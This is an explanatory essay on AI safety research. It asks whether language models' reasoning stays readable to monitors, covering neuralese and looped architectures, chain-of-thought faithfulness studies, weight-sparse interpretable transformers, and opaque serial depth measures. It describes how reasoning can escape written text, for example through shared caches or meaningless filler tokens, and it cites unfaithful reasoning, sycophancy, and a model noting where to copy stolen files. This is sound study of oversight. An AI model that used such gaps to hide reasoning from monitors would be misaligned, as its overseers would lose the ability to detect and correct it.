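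If GPT-6 Astra counts as a neuralese model, it arrived shortly before the end of that first 25%, but it is unclear whether it should count. The Manifold prediction market question *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* requires an architecture in which activations can pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming tokens. A model limited to a few loops seems not to meet this definition, but the definition concerns what the architecture allows, and the same layers could in principle run many more times.

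In December 2025, prices in that market implied a 5% chance that a leading model would qualify by January 2026, 22% by July 2026, 38% by January 2027 and 50% by July 2027. No leading model was publicly known to qualify by either of the first two dates. Those estimates had made this outcome likely, so it is little evidence of whether the later ones are too high. Very few people had traded in the market, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

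A looser question on Manifold, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, is closer to a forecast about readability. It asks about the end of 2030, and its creator intends to answer yes if people cannot follow a leading model's thinking. Written reasoning that became unintelligible during training would probably count, even in an ordinary transformer, so despite the title, a yes need not involve a new architecture. The probability of a yes was 86% in November 2025 and 70% in February 2026.

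One trader questioned why neuralese should be either opaque or useful. Researchers have found similar features inside models whatever human language they are using. The trader inferred that good interpretability tools might also decipher neuralese, and that a model that already has these shared concepts might gain little from special training to think in them. This is a reason to doubt that reasoning must be unreadable if it isn't written in words, but it depends on the vectors keeping their familiar meanings as the model learns to reason with them.

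### A larger break with language models

Some researchers expect a successor that does not reason mainly by predicting text at all. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that errors accumulate when a model generates one token after another. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

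(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that a 100-token answer contains no errors is about 37%. This calculation assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake, so it poorly describes models that check and correct their written reasoning.

LeCun set out an alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. At its centre is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change. One network turns an observation x, such as part of a video, into a representation sₓ. Another predicts the representation of what follows:

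ŝ_y = Pred(sₓ, z)

where z stands for whatever x leaves undetermined. Training reduces the distance between this prediction and the representation of the real continuation y. Because the system predicts a representation and not every pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree.

To act, the system generates several sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict their results and chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. Part of the cost comes from a module that the system cannot change by learning. LeCun argues that such a system would be controllable because its designers could build objectives and safety limits into the process that selects its actions. This resembles the proposal to separate an AI's knowledge from its goals so that people can inspect the goals.

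Setting the system's goals would not make its reasoning readable. The predicted states are vectors, and nothing in the design requires the system to describe them in words. The safety limits also depend on those vectors. If the vector for a future state leaves out an injured bystander, a rule against injuring people cannot block the plan that leads to that state. Researchers might train decoders to turn predicted states into pictures or sentences, but they would then have to check that the decoders left out nothing important.

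Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, shows that part of this approach works. It learned from more than a million hours of video and, after further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, could plan simple movements for a robot arm. LeCun left Meta to develop the wider programme at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. Moving objects on a table is still far from the work language models already do, so the result does not show that world models will replace them.

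Several other companies claim that the successors they are developing would be easier to interpret than a transformer. Pathway, which describes its work as post-transformer, introduced the Dragon Hatchling architecture in 2025. Pathway's Adrian Kosowski and colleagues report that only a small share of the model's artificial neurons are active at once, and that individual connections in its working memory strengthen when the text mentions a particular concept. They say it performs about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of up to a billion parameters.

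Sakana AI, co-founded by transformer co-inventor Llion Jones, makes a similar claim for its Continuous Thought Machine. This network runs for many internal steps before it answers. When it solves a maze, an observer can watch its attention move along the route. This works because a maze has a visible route, which a legal argument or a plan to deceive someone lacks.

Liquid AI grew out of research at MIT in which a network with only 19 control neurons learned to keep a car in its lane. Mathias Lechner and colleagues presented the network's small size as a way to make autonomous driving auditable. The company's later language models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, and its LFM2 series combines ordinary attention with short convolutions, which mix information from neighbouring tokens. Even if people can follow 19 neurons one by one, that gives little reason to expect that they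 could follow these language models in the same way.

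## The case that architecture is not the deciding factor

Both forecasts so far treat today's transformers as readable but differ on how long transformers will last. On a third view, readability depends mostly on how developers train a model and how hard they try to understand it. This view combines a pessimistic claim, that transformers were never readable enough to rely on, with an optimistic one, that their successors could be at least as readable. A person can accept either claim without the other.

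### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A chain of thought can leave out what determined the model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that the models often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, though in a fairly low percentage of responses.

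Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling the text a model writes before its answer "thinking". They accept that writing this text improves the model's answers, but deny that the improvement comes from the meaning a human reader finds in it.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) draws its main evidence from small transformers trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the path it found. Because the algorithm has exact rules, the researchers could check every step a trained model wrote. Valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct paths. The researchers then trained models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the steps for a different maze. Accuracy stayed high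 when all the records were swapped and dipped only when correct and swapped records were mixed. The paper also reports that, in some cases, models trained on swapped records did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem than models trained on correct ones.

These results are less damaging to monitoring than they first appear. Steps copied from another maze cannot supply intermediate results for this one, so the models were presumably solving the mazes in their activations. The argument from necessity concerns problems too long to solve that way. The maze models had also never learned English, so they had no habit of using words as people do. But Kambhampati and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. Training on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than training on correct steps.

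They conclude that any readability in the intermediate tokens "may be accidental" and could fade as developers reward models only for correct answers. They think developers should optimise these tokens for accuracy alone, even if that means replacing words with arbitrary vectors.

### How much a monitor needs to know

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, asks the same practical question as Emmons and colleagues, which is whether a model's written reasoning gives a monitor enough information. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that it might. METR compares this reasoning to a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning. If a model writes down the address of a server where it plans to copy stolen files, a monitor can raise the alarm even if the text never explains why the model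 chose that server.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires that a model be unable to reason about dangerous capabilities without the monitor catching it. This is weaker than requiring a completely faithful chain of thought, because the model can still do harmless work silently. But the condition is still demanding, and a model that meets it might no longer do so after further training.

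Part of the disagreement is about what a model's written reasoning is for. Kambhampati and colleagues mainly want to stop people from using it to decide whether an answer is right. In one of their experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted its correct and incorrect answers more. That is a good reason not to show customers the reasoning as proof, but a company can still search it for signs of sabotage.

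A monitor may have the relevant information and still misjudge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53%. All three judges accepted one analysis that described an impossible memory error.

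In a second study, a monitor reliably recognised when a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A simple rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the study does not show that the written reasoning helped. Together, the studies suggest that how much people can detect depends partly on the monitor, which developers can improve without changing the model's architecture.

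### How reasoning can leave the text of an ordinary transformer

A larger transformer may need its written reasoning less. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured how much models depended on their chains of thought to reach an answer. In one family, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its text more than smaller models, down to 810 million parameters, and larger ones, up to 175 billion. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models could not make good use of the text and the largest could often manage without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions whether this measure captures faithfulness, so these results are weak evidence about any particular model size.

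Training can also change a model's written reasoning while the architecture stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning alone, and the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek then retrained it on curated English examples. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this made its answers less accurate and brought no measured improvement in the validity of its reasoning steps. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls relying fully on written reasoning "a brittle strategy".

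In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers the claim that capable neural networks are inherently hard to interpret. If that is true, changing the architecture would make little difference. Potts replies that people built these networks and can observe everything inside them, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. But he admits that he cannot point to a case where interpretability has succeeded in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the problem by looking at activations.

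### Why different designs might learn the same things

The universality hypothesis is the main theoretical reason to think that interpretability research could still apply after a change of architecture. It holds that different neural networks trained on similar tasks tend to learn similar features and ways of combining them. For example, to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in", any good model needs some representation of the tower and of Paris. The vectors representing them would differ between architectures, so researchers would have to retrain their tools, but they would already know many of the concepts to look for.

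The evidence on small models is mixed. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found an average correlation of 0.74 between matched features in a transformer and a Mamba model, close to the 0.76 between two transformers trained from different random starting points. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features transfer between architectures.

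The hypothesis is also of limited use for monitoring. Wang and colleagues found that the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark, while a plan to mislead someone is much more complicated. Two models may also share concepts but combine them differently. The hypothesis applies only to models that learn similar tasks, so reinforcement learning could still shift a latent reasoner's vectors away from their familiar meanings.

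### What looping might make easier

A looped transformer reuses its layers, so it has fewer distinct weights to explain than an ordinary transformer of the same depth. This may simplify interpretation less than it seems to, because the same layer can do different work on each loop as its input changes. A looped transformer also has more computation to explain, and no fewer weights, than an ordinary model that has the same number of distinct layers and runs each one once.

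Looping may also make a model's intermediate states easier to interpret. If developers train a model to stop after different numbers of loops, the unembedding has to be able to turn the model's state at the end of each loop into a sensible token. Researchers could then apply the logit lens after every loop and pass the results to a monitor. Ordinary transformer training does not require intermediate layers to produce vectors that can be decoded this way.

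Such a readout is much less informative than connected prose. It might show that the model's leading answer changed from "Lyon" to "Paris" on the third loop, but not why. The model also passes the whole vector to the next loop, so it can use information that does not appear in the top-ranked token. The readouts could therefore help people interpret a looped model's activations, but they would not make up for the model no longer having to write down its plan.

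### Models built to be read

Developers can also train a model to be readable from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace what any of them does. During training, the researchers repeatedly kept only the largest weights in each matrix and gradually reduced how many they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

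The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. In one, the model had to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level, replacing each removed part's activation with its average value. The remaining parts are called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

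The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (components such as individual neurons) and nine connections. One neuron in an early layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the text.

A second circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether a list in the code is inside another list. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible diagram would be.

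To be this readable, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Setting more weights to zero also makes a model of a given size less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Doing so is still difficult, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

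Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to reach the frontier. They hope to build them up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger models. They also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed how the sparse model represented the quotation mark and used a bridge to apply that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the Alignment Forum announcement, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

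Later work has found a flaw in the method and some support for the idea behind it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an online replication, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but showed that the removal procedure can produce misleading circuits. Its author invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The procedure still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned this rule. The author attributes the problem to the procedure rather than to sparse training.

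Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than circuits in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones, so most weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models.

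An approach that may need less compute is to limit how many neurons are active instead of restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories that uses only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for guessing. In their experiments, cutting active neurons from 64 to eight required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance. Nobody knows whether these results hold for a model that can do more than write simple stories.

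All of these models are transformers, but their readability varies greatly because of constraints that developers chose. This is the best evidence that architecture alone does not determine how readable a model is. However, the evidence comes from very small models and concerns activations, not written reasoning.

### Telling the three views apart

The most informative experiment would compare an ordinary transformer with a looped or recurrent model of equal ability, trained the same way on the same data. Researchers would measure how often a monitor reading the models' chains of thought catches the same kinds of misbehaviour in each. If architecture matters little, the monitor should do about equally well on both. If the warnings about an opaque successor are right, it should do worse on the looped or recurrent model, and worse still as that model performs more steps between tokens. GPT-6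 Astra's lower monitorability cannot settle this by itself, because its training may have changed along with its depth.

A simpler test is to compare successive generations of ordinary transformers. If monitors catch less and less as developers scale these models up and train them harder, staying with transformers will not keep reasoning readable. If detection holds steady through several generations, there will be much less reason to believe the pessimistic half of this view, that reasoning can become unreadable even without a change of architecture.

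To test whether architecture matters for interpreting activations, researchers would need to put equal effort into different architectures and see whether their tools find complex features, such as plans and intentions, equally well in each. Finding features for single words would not be enough. If someone built a readable model that matched an ordinary one with twice the computation instead of 100 times, developers could realistically choose readability whatever architecture they used.

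## How much reasoning an architecture allows between readable steps

The disagreement about architecture is largely about how much reasoning a model can do in sequence before it has to produce readable text. Counting layers gives a rough answer for ordinary transformers. But it is unclear what counts as a layer in an unfamiliar design, or whether a transformer's small normalisation steps, which rescale its vectors, should count separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore define this quantity, which they call opaque serial depth, using a tool from computational complexity theory, the study of what resources a calculation needs.

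### Depth as the longest path through a circuit

They treat a network as a circuit, which breaks a calculation down into simple operations called gates. Wires between the gates carry numbers, all with the same fixed precision. Some gates combine two numbers by an associative operation, one where the grouping makes no difference, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger number. Others apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. An example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

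The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. It measures how many steps have to happen one after another, however much the circuit does in parallel. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last two. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, so 5,000 numbers need only 13 rounds. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be the time the whole calculation took.

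Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network f is the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P)

where C ranges over circuits that compute f, and P over the paths through C. This needs a limit on size, because an enormous lookup table could list the right output for every possible input and skip the reasoning altogether. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. The number of gates may grow with the square or cube of that number, for instance, but not exponentially.

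Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the network gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. All published depths for language models are upper bounds of this kind.

A small network shows how the counting works. It takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each, and outputs one number.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2.
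- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in two rounds (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would add one round to each of the two sums, for a total of 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would bring the total to 13. Depth depends mostly on the number of layers and grows only logarithmically with their width.

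### How readable text divides the path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a whole answer as one large circuit by joining the forward passes for all its tokens. Each pass takes the prompt and all earlier output tokens as inputs. They label a node "interpretable" if people can read it. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through an interpretable node.

In an ordinary transformer, every token is readable, so no chain of unreadable steps is longer than one forward pass. The key-value cache does not change this, because it never carries a result back to an earlier layer.

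Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, has 26 layers. Twenty-two of them attend only to the most recent 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text, so their depth depends on its length, T, and is 151 + 2 log₂ T each. The embedding, the final normalisation and the output add 48, which gives

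22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,490. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, or 11,662 at its maximum length. It has 27 times as many parameters as the smaller model, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high, and doubling the length of the text adds 20. If the largest model wrote a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, the longest path could reach about 117 million gates, but it would pass through a readable token at least once every 11,662 gates.

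The researchers also released a program that calculates bounds automatically. It takes seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours, but its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model has 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion are active for any token. Its calculated depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model with a similar number of active parameters.

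The researchers take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. However, their model had 28 layers and they measured it on a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and they measured it at its maximum length. The difference in layers alone would account for more than half of the gap. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported the opposite result from the same program, with 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger ordinary version. Much of the higher figure may arise because the program counts the work of sorting tokens by expert and then restoring their order, which makes the model run faster but isn't part of its reasoning. The better argument that mixture-of-experts models are shallower is that experts sit side by side, so a developer can add parameters by adding experts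 without making the network deeper.

### How depth grows in different designs

Exact bounds require the details of a particular model, but the rate at which depth grows depends on far fewer details. Here, L is the number of layers, D is the number of dimensions in each activation vector, and T is the number of tokens. O(…) gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

A feed-forward layer in a transformer multiplies and adds vectors of size D, so its depth is O(log D). An attention layer does the same and also sums over the T tokens it attends to, which adds O(log T). With L layers in sequence, the total is

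O(L(log T + log D))

In a recurrent network, an unreadable path can move up a layer or across to the next token. It can take at most L steps up and T steps across, and each has a depth of O(log D), so the total is

O((L + T) log D)

The number of serial steps in a recurrent layer grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas in a transformer's attention layer it grows only with the logarithm of that number. For a text of 100,000 tokens, attention needs 17 rounds of addition to combine them, while a recurrent layer needs 100,000 updates, one after another. The number of layers, L, and the number of tokens, T, are added rather than multiplied because the path of computation never returns from a higher layer to a lower one.

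A latent chain of thought removes that restriction. If people cannot read the vectors that it feeds back to the first layer, the path climbs through all L layers at every one of the T_cot latent steps:

O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D))

With persistent latent memory, unwritten reasoning can build up across sessions, so L, T and D no longer limit it. The number of times the model has run would still bound it, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that bound to be too high to be reassuring.

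### Why some recurrent layers stay shallow

The rate for recurrent networks does not apply to every model that passes a state from token to token. State-space models such as Mamba do this when they generate text, yet Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research find that their depth is only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer. This is because the update is linear in the state. In simplified form, it is

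hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where Aₜ and bₜ depend on the current input to the layer but not on the earlier state. Substituting the previous update into this one gives

hₜ = (AₜAₜ₋₁)hₜ₋₂ + (Aₜbₜ₋₁ + bₜ)

Combining two updates gives a single update of the same form, with one matrix and one vector, and doesn't require knowing the state. A computer can therefore combine 10,000 updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 14 rounds. This procedure is called a parallel scan.

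A classic recurrent network applies a non-linear function at each step, such as

hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Combining two of these steps puts one tanh inside another, which does not generally simplify to a single step of the same form. Each additional step makes the expression more complicated, so the computer has to calculate each state before the next.

Circuit depth is a property of the function that a Mamba model computes. A shallow circuit exists for that function, even though a deployed model usually updates its state one token at a time.

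Linear layers differ in how much depth they add. In Mamba, the matrix Aₜ is diagonal, so multiplying two of them means multiplying matching entries. DeltaNet layers, a type of linear attention, use non-diagonal matrices, so each product includes a sum of logarithmic depth, and every round of the scan adds this depth again. Kimi-K3 uses layers of this type and therefore has clearly more depth per layer than standard transformers. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the model had reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

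The parallelism that keeps these layers shallow also lets developers train them quickly on existing text. If a design can process a long known text in a few parallel rounds, the circuit that does so must be shallow. Commercial pressure for fast pretraining therefore tends to limit hidden sequential reasoning, though developers can still add recurrence after pretraining.

### What shallow circuits cannot compute

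Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that limiting a model's depth will limit what it can work out without writing out its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise earlier results showing that a circuit of limited depth can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one forward pass. For an input of n tokens, the circuit's depth is either constant or proportional to log n, depending on the assumptions.

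Theorists widely believe that some problems have no shallow circuits even though a computer can solve them step by step in a reasonable time. One is planning in a Markov decision process, which models situations where actions have partly random results and the best action now depends on the best actions later. If they are right, no amount of training would let a fixed transformer solve all sufficiently large problems of this type in one pass. A chain of thought changes this because each token starts another pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. Mamba's linear state does not avoid this limit, because the parallel scan keeps its circuits shallow too.

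These results support the argument from necessity, but they depend on unproven conjectures. They also describe what happens as problems grow arbitrarily large, so they cannot show how long a plan a particular 100-layer model can make in its activations. The theoretical limit may matter even for fairly small problems, or only for problems larger than any the model will be given.

### Loops, latent steps and shared caches

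Consider a transformer with four layers that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. The order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight layer passes. In general, with a layers before the loop, b layers inside it, c layers after it and k repetitions, the number of passes is

a + kb + c

which here is 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8. The model has the parameters of a four-layer transformer and roughly the depth of an eight-layer one. It then produces a token, and the count starts again.

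With a fixed number of loops, depth stays bounded however long the text becomes. If the same four layers instead took 1,000 latent steps, the unreadable path would include 4,000 layer passes, and another 1,000 steps would add 4,000 more. Some looped models can vary the number of loops from one token to the next. For these, Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum used in practice the most important figure to track.

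The table applies the growth rates to an imaginary model with 60 layers that processes 10,000 tokens.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Layer passes or state updates in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 60 |
| Transformer that runs all its layers twice | the same, multiplied by 2 | 120 |
| Non-linear recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) | about 10,060 |
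| Latent chain of thought with 1,000 steps | O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D)) | 60,000 |
| Persistent latent memory | no bound in L, T and D | no fixed limit |

The bound for looped transformers depends on how they store keys and values. Normally each loop has its own cache entries. The third loop at a new token, for example, reads what the third loop stored at earlier tokens, so information can move to later tokens and later loops but never back to an earlier loop.

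Storing separate entries for every loop takes a lot of memory, and developers can save some by making loops share entries. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five entries per token. The sixth loop overwrites the entry from the first, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads the first entry, which now holds a result from the previous token's sixth loop. The model can build on that result for another five loops and store the new result in the same place for the token after that.

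Each token can then add about five loops to a single unreadable path. After 1,000 tokens, the path could be about 5,000 loops long, even though the model never ran more than ten loops for any one token. The model would still have to produce tokens to reason at this length, but they could be meaningless filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that sharing the cache between loops makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens, as in a recurrent network. Knowing that a model uses only a few loops is therefore not enough to bound its depth, and neither is what OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra.

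A model may have such a path without having learned to use it. If developers train a looped transformer with separate cache entries and share them only afterwards to save memory, the model gets no practice during training in passing results back this way. If they also share entries during training, the first loop at each token has to wait for the sixth loop at the previous token, which removes most of the benefit of processing the whole text in parallel. The danger seems greatest if developers turn sharing on during reinforcement learning, because the model already generates tokens in order and could learn to exploit whatever the cache carries.

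### Deciding what counts as readable

The definition does not specify which nodes people can interpret, and the answer can change the result far more than any detail of the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Researchers can test whether an observer who sees only a node's contents can answer questions about what the model did. They can also consider whether training gave the node a natural language prior by mainly rewarding the model for imitating human writing or satisfying human readers.

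Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model based on Gemma 4, drafts 256 tokens at once and revises the whole draft in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current draft, which people can read, and a vector for each position, which they cannot read directly. The vector is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each token.

Engels and colleagues calculated that if the vectors are unreadable, the path runs through all 48 steps and the bound on depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the vectors are readable, the path ends after each step and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma model. The model they studied usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so even if the vectors are unreadable, its usual depth is about a third of the higher bound.

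The researchers tested which assumption was closer to the truth by removing most of the information from the vectors, keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position and flattening the probabilities of all the others. Scores on coding, maths and science benchmarks did not fall. Keeping only tokens with a probability of at least 3% worked equally well. Most of those tokens were the final word, a similar word or a word that ended up nearby, so the vectors seem to hold mainly guesses about the text rather than a separate line of reasoning. The researchers warn that this argument "is not airtight" and that heavy reinforcement learning could make such vectors more opaque.

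This also connects the two senses of "interpretable". Opaque serial depth was meant to show when a model has to reason in text, but a tool that could read the vectors between steps would reduce it just as making the model write would. The tool would have to be very reliable, because if researchers wrongly mark a vector as readable, the calculated depth falls while the hidden reasoning continues.

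People may read a model's intermediate steps correctly and still learn little about why it reached its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Both drafts are readable, but neither includes the reason for the change, which a chain of thought often would. Two models with the same opaque serial depth can therefore differ greatly in how well people understand them.

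### Redwood Research's practical version

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that companies could apply before training a model, without first checking whether its text is understandable. They replace the general notion of a readable node with a "natural-language-rooted node". They call their measure natural-language-rooted node-separated depth, or NLS depth.

To qualify, a node must first be trained to produce material that people can understand, such as prose, code or images. Developers must not later expand its possible outputs beyond the tokens that got their meanings from this training, or modify the model to treat those tokens as another type of data. An extra rule bars them from sending gradients back through the tokens, since this could gradually give words meanings that people can't recognize.

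These rules settle several borderline cases. Some researchers have trained models to reason in newly invented tokens with no assigned meaning. Each token carries few bits, but it is not rooted in natural language, so every step adds to the depth. Sheffield and colleagues also count DiffusionGemma's vectors as opaque. Other models feed a weighted mixture of several tokens into the next step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the mixture readable because it consists of ordinary tokens and the model has had no special training to use it. Sheffield and colleagues disagree, because a mixture of words never occurs in human writing.

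NLS depth also changes the circuit by letting each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and limiting the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. A fixed limit is easier to apply to a single model than a polynomial one, which has a precise meaning only for a family of networks of increasing size. The more powerful gates make circuits shallower, since one gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the products and apply ReLU. Two 16-bit numbers can also share a wire. These and other changes lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954.

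The model itself is the same, so a depth has little meaning without the rules used to calculate it. For models whose designs are secret, Redwood Research recommends giving depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model, calculated in the same way. For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the width of the residual stream, S is the length of the text and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens would have a depth of about 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900.

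No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Redwood Research finds that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. At the recent growth rate of training compute, this implies that depth increases by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A company could double a model's depth at once by running all of its layers twice.

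The measure can mislead by similar amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears unusually deep because each of its 61 layers runs a long normalisation procedure twice, which adds about 12,200 to the length of one path. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it could not carry out a hidden plan. Without it, the longest path would be 25% shorter. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition and suggests a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

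Errors of this size matter when comparing an ordinary transformer with one that loops two or three times, but they hardly matter for long latent chains. With 1,000 latent steps, even Gemma 3 1B would reach a depth of nearly 2 million, more than 100 times that of any open model that reasons in text.

Depth also doesn't measure how many models share an opaque state. A thousand agents that exchange vectors could do far more hidden work than one recurrent model, even if no single path of computation were much longer. Redwood Research therefore proposes also tracking the total number of operations that a group of models can perform without communicating in natural language.

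### What a bound on depth leaves out

NLS depth does not rise when reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues defined it this way because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. They also worry that if clean English earned a better score, companies would train their models to write it whether or not it reflected the reasoning. As a result, a model can have a low NLS depth even if nobody can follow its chain of thought, or if the chain of thought is readable but leaves out what determined the answer.

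Researchers can partly test for this by paraphrasing the model's reasoning and checking whether the model still reaches the right answers. If its performance holds up, the model is probably relying on the words' ordinary meaning. If performance drops, the words may have carried other information, although the cause can be harmless. For example, rewording sometimes removes expressions of doubt, and that alone can make a model do worse.

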